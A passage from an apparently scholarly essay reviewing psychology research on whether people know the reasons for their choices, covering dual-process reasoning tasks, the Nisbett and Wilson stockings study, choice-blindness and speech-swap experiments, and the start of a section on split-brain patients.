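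Participants chose between two options, so a guess would be right half the time. Bago and De Neys reply that people were not guessing throughout, because on easier versions, where the stereotype and the numbers agree, they were right at both stages 91 percent of the time. They may still have guessed sometimes. On the easier syllogisms the fast answer was wrong about 23 percent of the time, and if all those errors were unlucky guesses, there would have been about as many lucky ones. Lucky guesses could then make up as much as half of the fast correct answers on the hard syllogisms, and a quarter on the hard stereotype problems (author's calculation). The true shares are probably smaller, because participants were usually confident in these answers.

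A fast answer can also rest on a reason. Someone who notices the 995 technicians and clicks "technician" in less than three seconds has used the relevant fact, even if she didn't put it into words. So the figures are good evidence that extra thinking seldom changes the answers to such problems, but weaker evidence that people answered without reasons.

### What happens the first time

Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven studies with the bat-and-ball problem. Many of the people who solved it after thinking had already solved it under pressure. Bago and De Neys conclude that these people think in order to check an answer they already have.

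That may be true only of people who have had some practice. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people fifty versions of the problem, such as one about a building with 340 dogs and cats and 300 more dogs than cats. Participants had five seconds to give a first answer while remembering a pattern. For 38 of them, both the first and second answers were mostly wrong throughout the hour, usually without any sign of learning from the repetition. Ten started out wrong but worked out how to solve the problem before the 20th version.

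The other fourteen eventually got the first problem right, but only five of them were right at the fast stage. The other nine corrected a wrong first guess. Some of the five may have remembered the solution, since 26 of the 62 participants said they had seen the original problem before. Once people had worked out the answer once or twice, they usually gave it immediately on later problems.

This affects how to interpret the earlier percentages. Each person in the 2017 experiments answered four hard problems of each type, so someone who worked out how to solve the first could have answered the other three quickly and correctly. Those three answers would count as right from the start, although the person had needed to think to learn the method. An answer that arrives by itself may come from earlier deliberation, as "forty-two" does for six sevens.

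Cognitive ability seems to matter in a similar way. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that it correlated more strongly with giving a right first answer (0.44) than with correcting a wrong one (0.22). De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, suggests that people with higher ability may have practised the relevant rules more thoroughly, but says that there is little direct evidence for this.

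De Neys also proposes that people start to deliberate when their uncertainty between intuitive answers passes a threshold. If two answers come to mind with strengths *I*₁ and *I*₂, each between 0 and 1, the thinker's uncertainty is 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|. If "ten cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "five cents" only 0.2, her uncertainty is 0.3, and she will probably say ten cents. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7, her uncertainty is 0.9, and she stops to think. Thinking may weaken one of the answers, turn up an argument for the other or produce a third, and she continues until her uncertainty drops below the threshold.

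The selection account fits part of this, since both answers come to mind without being chosen and deliberation can consist of choosing between them. But in De Neys's model, deliberation can also produce new answers, and it may never begin if there is one strong candidate. De Neys presents the model as a rough sketch and acknowledges that the formula is probably too simple. For instance, it assigns the same uncertainty to two equally weak intuitions as to two equally strong ones.

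### Problems that people have to work out

In a review of attempts to hinder deliberation, De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll that used a wide range of classic reasoning problems. Hindering deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 percent. Deliberation therefore helped modestly, but psychologists chose these problems because a tempting wrong answer competes with a principle most adults already know. That makes them useful for studying temptation, but they are a poor sample of what people think about.

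Beucler and De Neys used the two-response method with word puzzles that depend more on finding an answer than on resisting one. They asked people for a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". According to Hendrick, in *Rethinking Fast and Slow*, people had already thought of about 70 percent of their correct final answers within six to eight seconds, while also remembering a pattern. Deliberation helped more when the solution was further in meaning from the three clues. It seems to have let people search more widely and put aside associations that led nowhere, so it affected which candidates came up as well as which one they kept.

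Multiplying 47 by 36 is even less like the bat-and-ball problem. Very few people would have 1,692 in mind after three seconds. Someone who gets there first works out 282 (47 × 6) and 1,410 (47 × 30), then adds them. If she misremembers 282 as 272, her answer will be 1,682. Since a slip in one step changes the answer, it is hard to see how she could have invented the steps afterwards to explain it.

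Whether conscious thinking changes an answer depends a lot on whether the thinker already has one. Nobody has a method practised enough to settle a question like Jones's choice between two jobs in three seconds. But people may still lean strongly towards one job early on and spend the rest of the week defending it. The two-response method cannot easily test this because researchers don't know which job is the correct answer.

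### Reasons for whatever answer one has

Peter Wason's selection task shows how people can defend an answer they did not reason their way to. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and you can see B, L, 3 and 7. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule that every card with a B on one side has a 3 on the other? Most people choose B, or B and 3. The right answer is B and 7, because a B behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 3 could.

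Wason and Jonathan Evans (1975), in *Dual Processes in Reasoning?*, changed the rule to say that a card with a B does not have a 3. Most people still chose B and 3, which was now correct, and explained that these cards could prove the rule false. When the same people saw the rule without the "not", they tended to choose B and 3 again, but now explained that these cards could prove it true. If their explanations had led to their choices, people who understood the need to look for exceptions to one rule should have looked for exceptions to the other. It seems more likely that they were drawn to the symbols the rule mentioned and then found a logical-sounding reason.

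Evans and Wason (1976) followed this up in *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task* by giving people the problem with a supposedly correct solution and asking them to explain it. Different groups received different solutions, only one of which was right, and people generally explained with confidence why theirs was correct.

This is good evidence that people can easily produce reasons for an answer they didn't reach themselves, but weaker evidence about how they justify their own answers. Participants had been led to believe that the solution was right, much like a student who looks up the answer at the back of a textbook and tries to see why it holds. Those who found a bad reason for a false answer made a mistake in reasoning, but they weren't claiming that the reason had produced the answer.

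In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier (2016) had participants solve a series of reasoning problems and write an argument for each answer. Participants then saw other people's answers and arguments and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers used a trick from studies of choice blindness. They presented each participant's own answer and argument as somebody else's, and showed a different answer as the participant's own. Among the people who didn't notice the switch, 56 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in another rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier.

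Participants may have rejected their own arguments partly out of loyalty to the answer they now believed was theirs. But they did so more often when their original answer had been wrong than when it had been right, and loyalty alone wouldn't explain that. They evidently could see the faults in their arguments but hadn't looked for them in their own reasoning. They probably didn't test an argument much when they wrote it, because they already had an answer and just needed to give a reason for it.

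The same result is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning only justifies answers people have already reached. People who examined an argument critically were better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and could change their answers as a result. Conscious reasoning seems to be more effective when applied to someone else's answer, which may be why it helps to have a friend read through your plans.

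A reason that comes after the answer can also be sound. De Neys reports that people who were right at the fast stage often struggled to say why, but could usually justify the answer once they had time to think. Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues (2024), in *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, asked 300 people to justify fast answers and slow ones. In two of the three tasks, people who had answered correctly were more likely to give a good justification if they had answered slowly.

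Someone might see at once that the ball costs five cents, and only then add the bat's $1.05 and get $1.10. The sum is an excellent reason to believe her answer, even though she found it afterwards. In Jefferson's terms she has justified her answer, and she would be confabulating only if she sincerely said she had reached it by adding up the prices. So the late reasons that the timing claim predicts need not be false, and they can still affect what a person believes. If the sum had come to $1.20, she might have changed her mind.

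### Four pairs of identical stockings

A choice between products may have no correct answer, so researchers have to find out what influenced the choice and compare that with the reasons the person gives. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected such comparisons in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In their best-known example, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the share of people choosing each one was 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent from left to right.

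When the researchers asked why, people cited qualities such as the knit, weave and sheerness. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers are used to looking around before they choose, and so favour what they see later. They concluded that people asked for a reason usually rely on common ideas about what makes stockings good rather than on any memory of how they decided, and that an outsider would give much the same reasons.

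If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. But 16 chose the third and 21 the fourth, so position must have changed the choice of at least 11 people (author's calculation). It may have influenced all 52, but some of those who said it hadn't affected them could have been right.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) made a related objection in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. Nisbett and Wilson could see the influence of position because they compared many customers, while each customer had made only one choice and could not know what she would have chosen if the same stockings had been in the opposite order. Smith and Miller also complained that the theory was hard to refute, because if someone did give the correct reason, Nisbett and Wilson could say that her general ideas happened to be right. They thought it would be more useful to ask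 when people have access to their mental processes than whether they do.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), published in the journal *Philosophy*, takes the objection further. It argues that the stocking study tests knowledge of what caused a decision process, while introspection is meant to reveal the process itself. It also argues that psychologists have confused introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it.

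Suppose a customer felt the last pair, thought it was finer than the others and chose it for that reason. "The knit seemed finer" would be a true report of how she decided, even though she was wrong about the stockings and didn't know that coming last had made the pair seem better. The study provides no evidence either way on whether customers decided like this, because nobody recorded what they were thinking as they felt the stockings. A customer who picked the last pair on a whim and thought of the knit only when the researcher asked would have given the same answer.

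The objection doesn't excuse the customers' denial that position had affected them, though. That was a claim about causes, and they couldn't have supported it no matter how closely they attended to their own thoughts. It would have been better to say they didn't know.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's examples concerns where an idea came from. In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. Many soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint. One, a professor of psychology, said he had thought of monkeys swinging through trees.

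Maier's subjects may have been right about why swinging the cord was a good idea, since that would bring it within reach, but they were wrong about why the idea had occurred to them. Their mistake was about how the idea was generated, which is generally agreed to happen mostly outside awareness. A person can make that mistake and still know why she accepted the idea once she had it.

### A hundred choices between two homes

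Testing whether people know their reasons requires options that really differ and enough choices from each person to show what guides them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) set out to meet both conditions in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices, each between two options with nine features. In two studies the options were imaginary rental homes, which differed in features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Everybody saw the same pairs in one of these studies, and each person saw a new set in the other, to check whether the results depended on the pairs. In a further study the options were real films, described by features such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

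Afterwards participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and rated how well each described what they had done:

- deciding by a single feature and ignoring the others;
- counting every feature that matters as equally important;
- noticing only which option is better on a feature, and not by how much.

The researchers then worked out what each person had actually done from her choices. The standard model of such choices gives every feature a weight, multiplies it by how well the option scores on that feature and adds up the results:

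value = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₉*a*₉

Suppose a person choosing between two homes gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and cares about nothing else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.675 + 0.04, or about 0.72. Home B scores 0.4 and 1.0, so its value is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and the person should choose A. Someone who counted size and kitchen equally would get 1.1 for A and 1.4 for B, and choose B. One such choice reveals little, but from 100 or more a computer can find the weights and the method that best predict what a person picked. Only 40 percent of participants used the standard model. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which could have made people who accurately described a shortcut look mistaken.

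To measure how accurately people reported their weights, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights each person reported with the nine that fitted her choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. They counted a person's report of her method as correct only if she was right about whether she had used each of the three shortcuts. There were six possible methods, so guessing would be correct about 17 percent of the time.

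| Who reported | People | Average correlation for weights | Whole method correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers, homes, same pairs for all | 237 | 0.80 | 35% |
| Choosers, homes, new pairs for each | 251 | 0.86 | 36% |
| Choosers, films | 235 | 0.57 | 47% |
| Observers of the first group | 212 | 0.63 | Lower than the choosers |
| Observers of the film group | 209 | 0.32 | Lower than the choosers |
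| Experts predicting the results for homes | 147 | 0.44 | 36% |

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes used only one feature, and anyone who correctly named it scored a perfect 1. Without the people who used only one feature, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. The results were also similar when the researchers left out the features people had ignored, so people did not score well merely by knowing which features those were.

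The observers were included to test Nisbett and Wilson's idea that an outsider could do as well as the chooser. Each observer saw all 100 of one chooser's choices and tried to work out the weights and method behind them, with a bonus for accuracy that the choosers hadn't been offered. The observers did fairly well on homes, so watching what a person picks can reveal a lot about her reasons. But the choosers' reported weights explained twice as much of the variation as the observers' for homes and five times as much for films, so the choosers must have been drawing on something besides their own behaviour.

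Introspection is the obvious explanation, but choosers might also have known from long experience that, say, they hate small rooms. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in background. Neither finding rules out this kind of self-knowledge, since someone can know that she hates small rooms without having rented many homes, and an observer would not know this about her just from being the same age.

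To get predictions, the researchers described the homes task to 147 specialists in decision making who hadn't heard of it. Their average guess for the weights was 0.44, about half the true figure, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Senior academics were furthest off, at 0.32. But the specialists were almost exactly right about the method, so they hadn't underestimated people in every respect. Many had probably learned about the stockings study as students and drawn too broad a lesson from it.

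The task may still make introspection look more accurate than it usually is. With a table of nine features, it is obvious what to consider, whereas the smell of a hallway might sway someone looking round a real flat without her noticing. Participants also had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They could hardly have made 100 similar choices without settling on some kind of rule. By the fiftieth pair, a participant who always took the bigger home presumably had that rule in mind before she looked at the table, so her reason came before her answer. It is harder to say what happened on the first pair. She may have had a reason then too, or she may have picked a home on impulse, noticed that it was larger and kept choosing the larger one.

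Some people were almost perfect and others did worse than chance. None of the researchers' measures, including how introspective people considered themselves, reliably predicted who would do well, so a person's confidence that she knows why she chose something is a poor guide to whether she does.

### Thinking aloud

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) offers a way to predict when people's accounts of their thinking are accurate. They held that people can report what they are attending to while they attend to it, and for a short time afterwards if the task was brief. The best way to get such reports is to have someone say her thoughts aloud as she works, without explaining them. If a researcher asks about something she never attended to, or why she did something, she has to infer the answer. Having to explain her thoughts can also change how she does the task,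 but just saying them aloud usually doesn't.

The evidence fits quite well with the idea that people can report what they attended to. The stocking customers probably never attended to position, so they had nothing to report about it. Someone choosing a home by size did attend to size. A person multiplying 47 by 36 aloud could report 282 and 1,410 as she reached them, but not how she got 42 for 7 times 6, because that answer came without any steps she could have attended to.

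In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, Byrd also uses thinking aloud to test whether people correct themselves on the bat-and-ball problem and similar ones. The rate of correct answers without any sign of reflection ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, with the higher figures on the bat-and-ball problem. Byrd also describes a review of 59 studies by Meyer and Frederick, who doubt that most correct answers come without reflection. They note that people who say ten cents often know how they got it, typically by subtracting a dollar from $1.10. A wrong answer can therefore have a reason that came before it and that the person can accurately report. In one of their tests, almost half of the online participants stuck with ten cents after being told it was wrong.

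Silence doesn't prove that nothing happened, since someone might reflect for a moment without saying so. A researcher also can't use the think-aloud method on a spoken reply to a dinner invitation, because a person can't say her thoughts aloud while she is turning down a friend. If she explains the reply to her sister later, the explanation depends on her memory, and by then she has also heard herself say that she was swamped.

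## Choice blindness and swapped speech

Suppose that when you told your sister why you had turned down dinner, you had actually accepted, and someone had secretly changed your answer. You might protest at once, or sincerely explain a decision you never made. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden have been setting up situations like this for about twenty years, first by swapping photographs and later by swapping the words people hear themselves say.

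### The face the participant had rejected

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter held up both pictures, the participant pointed to one, and the experimenter laid them face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, the participant then picked up the picture and explained the choice.

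For three of those six, the experimenter had hidden a card with the other face behind each picture. He slid the hidden card across and covered the chosen picture with his sleeve. About two seconds after pointing to one woman, the participant was holding a photograph of the other.

The analysis excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13 percent) on the spot. The researchers then interviewed everyone, asking increasingly pointed questions before revealing the trick, and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the swapped faces. Even counting people who also picked out faces that had not been swapped, participants detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps.

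The women in each pair did not look much alike. One set of pairs averaged 5.7 for similarity on a ten-point scale and another averaged 3.4, and people missed swaps about equally often in both. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but they caught at most 27 percent at the time. In an earlier computer version, participants detected only 37 percent of the swaps, although an eye tracker showed that they looked at the faces both while choosing and while giving their reasons.

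Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. The explanations they consider all allow for participants having made a real choice. A participant may not have stored the face in any detail, or may have forgotten it within two seconds. The new picture may have overwritten her memory of the old one, or she may have remembered the old one and never compared the two.

The swaps are more informative about explanations. Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the swapped face, which can't have been their reasons when they chose. For example, someone who had picked a blonde said she liked the woman's dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original. Someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen her because she smiled. Many reasons, such as "she has a nice face", would have suited either.

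### Reasons for real and swapped choices

Independent raters who didn't know which reasons followed a swap found those reasons just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. One would expect this if people also explain their real choices by looking at the picture in their hand and saying what is nice about it.

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) looked more closely for differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. They recorded 80 new participants and, after removing detected swaps, had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. In about half of the recordings, the experimenter nodded and asked follow-up questions to keep the person talking for up to a minute. The researchers counted pauses, laughter, nouns, first-person pronouns and hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think", and also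 compared the explanations using software that estimates how similar texts are in meaning.

The researchers had expected huge differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. If people had to invent an explanation, for instance, they should have paused more often, but they didn't. Only two of more than thirty measures differed significantly, and only in the longer recordings. People explaining real choices used slightly more nouns (8.9 percent of their words against 7.8) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7 percent against 3.7). Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, and two such small differences could easily arise by chance among so many comparisons. By contrast, the same word counts showed more than twenty differences between men and women.

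But the wording of a reason is weak evidence of where it came from. Johansson and colleagues mention that untrained people do little better than chance at telling true statements from lies by their wording, and that carefully tuned software gets only about 60 to 65 percent right. This is so even though the liars presumably knew they were lying. So a remembered explanation and a made-up one could sound the same.

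People may also cite a real preference to explain a choice that was not theirs. One participant, explaining a swapped face, said that she liked big eyes. She may always have liked them, chosen the original face partly for that reason, and then looked for big eyes in the swapped one and found them. Her taste would then have existed before her answer, but her account of this particular choice was still a confabulation. The comparison shows how easily people can explain a choice they didn't make, but not how often they invent reasons for the choices they did make. The researchers wrote only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decisions.

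### Choices that people care about

In a commentary on the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that choosing between two faces is unimportant. Few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier, and making up a reason may be easier than accepting that something has gone wrong with your choice. They suggested testing moral decisions.

The Lund group replied with an experiment in which they had asked supermarket shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas, pick one, and sample it again while explaining their choice. Before the second sample, the experimenters switched the contents of the containers. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed at most a fifth of the switches at the time.

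Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, then tested moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some people rated general principles and others current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing opposite versions of two statements. Someone who had completely agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now saw a 9 beside the statement that it should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of their answers and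 explain them.

Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, and 69 percent left at least one uncorrected. At least once, 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view. Raters who read the transcripts without knowing the participants' ratings estimated how strongly each speaker agreed with the statement. Their estimates correlated at least as strongly with the reversed ratings (0.71) as with the unchanged ones (0.59).

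Moore and Haggard were partly right that it matters how much people care. Participants noticed 41 percent of the reversals immediately, about three times the rate for faces, though this may be partly because statements are easier to remember. The more strongly they had agreed or disagreed, the more likely they were to notice. Politically active people were also better at spotting reversals in statements about current issues. But even when people had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31 percent of the reversals.

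Almost nobody realised that the researchers had changed the form. People who noticed a problem said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. These were sensible conclusions, since people often make such mistakes and completed forms don't normally change. Someone who saw her own 9 beside a statement and concluded that she agreed with it also had good evidence. She was inferring her opinion from the form, much as an observer would, but she may still have had an opinion when she filled it in.

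It is also easy to argue for the other side of a public controversy, because most people have heard its arguments. The participants must have adopted their reasons for the reversed views after the swap, but they might have had reasons for their original ratings before they gave them.

Other evidence is mixed on whether a choice's importance to the person affects choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no such effect, but Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, cite a later study that seems to disagree. They also cite evidence that people who are more confident in a choice are more likely to notice a swap. Weak preferences therefore probably explain some choice blindness, but not all of it.

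### Reasons that still fit the original choice

Chatbot companies often pay people to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online to do a similar task with 20 pairs of answers each. For four of the pairs, the page that asked people to explain their choice presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected, and 39 people objected to none.

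The two answers differed in content, so Wu could check which one each person's reason fitted. In 21 percent of the swaps, the reason fitted the answer on the screen. One person had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. She was then shown an answer that mistakenly called Lucifer a planet, and she praised it for being specific and accurate. In another 34.5 percent, the reason fitted the answer the person had originally chosen. For example, someone praised an answer for its details about what Columbus wanted to do, although those details were in the original answer. In another 35.5 percent, the reason was too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it".

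People in the second group can't have got their reasons from the screen, so they must have remembered something about their choice. They may not have read the page closely enough to see that it showed a different answer. If so, their failure to notice the swap is weak evidence about their access to their reasons. But they may have remembered the text they chose rather than what made them choose it. Language models also did most of the sorting, although people checked the results.

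Some participants may also have had little reason to prefer either answer. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, and guessing would give about 50 percent. Comparing two unfamiliar answers for pay may be more like choosing between strangers' faces than having an opinion about surveillance.

### Noticing a swap without saying so

Nine of Wu's participants did not object to any of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed the swaps at the time but taken them for a fault in the website, or they may have realized what had happened only when answering the questionnaire made them think about it.

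Moore and Haggard suspected that some people in the face experiments had noticed the swap but didn't want to tell the experimenter. The Lund group's best evidence against this comes from interviews. They asked participants who had reported nothing whether they would notice if somebody swapped the faces in such an experiment, and 84 percent said yes. Many were astonished to learn that it had just happened. It would be odd for someone to hide that she had noticed and then fake surprise.

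But people's trust in the experimenter does affect what they report. Marchant and colleagues had 77 students choose between faces on a computer and justify each choice by pressing one of seven buttons. Six named features such as the eyes or the mouth, and the seventh read "I chose the other card". The computer swapped the face on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. After the eighth pair, two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error message, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. He acted confident with one group and admitted to the other that he didn't really know what he was doing.

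| Swap | Competent researcher | Incompetent researcher | No error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error (pair 7) | 15% detected | 11% | 13% |
| Soon after it (pair 10) | 11% | 44% | 13% |
| Later (pair 14) | 15% | 30% | 29% |

The groups had only about 25 students each, and the difference on the last swap could easily be due to chance. Still, the rise to 44 percent suggests that some students could tell the face was wrong but ordinarily wouldn't have reported it. After meeting the incompetent researcher, they may have checked the pictures more carefully, or been more willing to blame the computer instead of themselves. Even so, more than half of that group justified a face they hadn't chosen.

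Marchant and colleagues also describe a 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues, who repeated the face experiment but had an interviewer help some participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With the interview, detection of swaps rose from 33 to 80 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that there was no choice to remember. But dwelling on a choice might also fix the chosen face in memory, which would help participants notice a swap even if they learned nothing more about their reasons.

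People may also register a swap without being able to report it. Wu cites a 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues, who measured participants' pupils and found signs that some had detected swaps they did not report. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found that people in Argentina were less confident about swapped answers than about unchanged ones, even when they hadn't detected the swap. They interpret this as unconscious detection. But people may mostly miss swaps on questions they were already unsure about, which would lower the average confidence in undetected swapped answers even if nobody had registered the swaps.

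### Hearing yourself say another word

It seems much harder to be wrong about a word you have just said than about a photograph, which comes from outside and can easily be lost track of. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, tested this with the Stroop task, in which people see colour names printed in coloured letters and have to name the colour of the letters. If the word "green" appears in grey letters, the right answer is "grey", but the written word tends to interfere.

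Participants wore sealed headphones that played their own voice to them as they spoke. The researchers secretly recorded them saying "green". Later, when a participant saw the word "green" in grey letters and correctly said "grey", the software blocked her voice and played her recorded "green" instead. Sometimes it did the reverse. Immediately afterwards, the screen displayed "What did you say?"

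The researchers planned four swaps for each of 78 speakers, or 312 in all. They had to abandon 16 and excluded 12 in which the speaker had named the wrong colour. They also excluded 129 that came after a speaker had first detected a swap, because she would then have been listening for them. This left 155. In 92 of these, the recording was timed almost perfectly, starting 5 to 20 milliseconds after the speaker's own word. Speakers detected 32 percent of the well-timed swaps, counting even vague suspicions, and 56 percent of the others (author's calculation).

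When the researchers hadn't swapped anything, people almost always answered the question by repeating what they had said. After the 91 undetected swaps, they responded in several ways:

| Response to an undetected swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported saying the inserted word | 35 | 38.5% |
| Corrected herself without prompting, as in "I mean grey" | 15 | 16.5% |
| Gave the right word, and later explained that she had been correcting a mistake | 27 | 29.7% |
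| Gave the right word, but it was unclear what she thought she had said | 14 | 15.4% |

Lind and colleagues count the first three responses as accepting the inserted word, since these speakers believed they had said it. These responses account for 85 percent of the undetected swaps, or about half of all 155 swaps (author's calculation).

Lind and colleagues argue that this is a problem for theories such as Levelt's, on which speakers check what they hear against a message they already have. Speakers who did this should have noticed immediately that the word was not theirs. Lind and colleagues prefer a view closer to Dennett's, that a speaker's intention is often partly open and she listens to herself to help work out what she has said. They add that speakers do sometimes have a clear and detailed plan.

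The people who corrected themselves are a problem for this interpretation. In 42 of the 91 undetected swaps, the speaker thought she had said the wrong word and gave the right one. To do that, she must have had something to compare the word with. It could have been the message that led her to say "grey", or her memory of the grey letters on the screen. People were also asked what they had said, not what they had meant to say, so some of the 35 who answered "green" may have known that they had meant "grey".

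Even someone with a definite message can reasonably accept the inserted word. Suppose you mean to say "grey" but hear yourself say "green". Either you made a slip, which participants did on about 2 percent of trials, or the headphones played something you didn't say, which you might give a 1 in 100,000 chance. A slip is then 2,000 times more likely. Even if the feel of your mouth movements counted 100 to 1 against a slip, a slip would still be 20 times more likely (author's illustration). Lind and colleagues also think that speakers weigh several kinds of evidence in this way. But the conclusion is about which word you said, and your message is part of the evidence.

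The experiment made a slip especially plausible. The inserted word was always the one written on the screen, which is the word people say by mistake in a Stroop task. The Swedish words for grey and green, *grå* and *grön*, also begin with the same consonants, so saying one feels much like saying the other. Lind and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably reject an inserted word that made no sense, such as "mat" when naming a picture of a cat.

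The two-thirds figure is also a share of swaps, not of people. The researchers excluded every swap after a person's first detection, so each of the 64 detections they analysed came from a different person. This means that 64 of the 78 speakers suspected something at least once (author's calculation), although very few were certain, and some mentioned it only after the researchers had explained the trick.

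People hear their own voice mainly through the bones of the skull but other people's voices through the air, which is why a recording of your own voice sounds strange. Lind and colleagues filtered the recordings in their experiment to make them sound more natural, but Meekings, Boebinger and colleagues (2015) point out in *Do We Know What We're Saying?* that this corrected only some of the difference.

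The headphones also couldn't block sound travelling through bone, so speakers may have heard a trace of "grey" along with "green". Lind and colleagues had already argued that speakers' acceptance of the inserted word was more striking because they had evidence against it from both bone-conducted sound and the feeling of speaking. But the headphones played the voice 8 to 10 decibels louder than normal speech, which may have drowned out that evidence. In that case, the experiment would exaggerate how much speakers ordinarily rely on hearing their own voice.

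In their reply, *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) maintain that speakers listen to themselves partly to understand what they are saying. They describe the experiment as a test between theories on which a speaker checks what she hears against a clear intention and theories on which she uses the sound of her voice more actively. The experiment is good evidence that speakers can be wrong about which words are theirs. It is much weaker evidence that the participants lacked an intention, since the task gave everyone a definite thing to say.

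People use their movements as well as sound to decide whether they did something. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the reverse of choice blindness. People confidently rejected the outcome they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement. They apparently paid more attention to whether the movement was right than to whether the face was. People therefore infer what they chose partly from what they remember doing, and can mistakenly reject an outcome they chose as well as accept one they didn't.

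Lind and colleagues expect people to accept inserted words in ordinary conversation too, because there is usually no single correct thing to say. That is plausible when only the wording changes. If you told your friend you were "swamped" and heard yourself say "snowed under", you might never notice. Changing the gist would better test whether you had a message in mind. Suppose you said "I'd love to, but I'm swamped" and heard "I'd love to, and I'm free". If you then asked what time to come, you probably hadn't been set on refusing. If you said, "Sorry, I mean I can't", you would have mistaken the inserted words for your own while still knowing that you had meant to refuse.

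## Split-brain patients and invented explanations

The Lund researchers knew which face a participant had chosen, but not why. With a small group of epilepsy patients, researchers can come closer to knowing the cause of an action, because they can prompt it themselves with a picture or word that the patient cannot name. They then ask the patient to explain the action.

### A picture that reaches half the brain

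The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to keep seizures from spreading between them. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study*, report that these "split-brain" patients seemed ordinary after they recovered. The brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what the bundle was for.

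In the 1960s Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began to find out by sending information to one hemisphere at a time. Both eyes send what lies left of the point you are looking at to the right hemisphere, and what lies right of it to the left hemisphere. Normally both hemispheres soon have all the information, because the corpus callosum passes it across and people move their eyes. To prevent this, the experimenter has a split-brain patient stare at a dot and flashes a picture to one side of it, too briefly for the patient to look at it directly.

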